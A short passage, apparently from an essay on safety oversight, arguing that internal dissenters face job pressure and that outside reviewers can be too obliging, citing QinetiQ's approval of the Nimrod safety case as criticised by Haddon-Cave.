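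An outsider can't tell which account is right, but an employee who has to write the next dissenting report will have heard both and has a job to lose. Outside reviewers are harder to intimidate, which is a good reason to want them, but they can still be too obliging. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the work when it should have refused.
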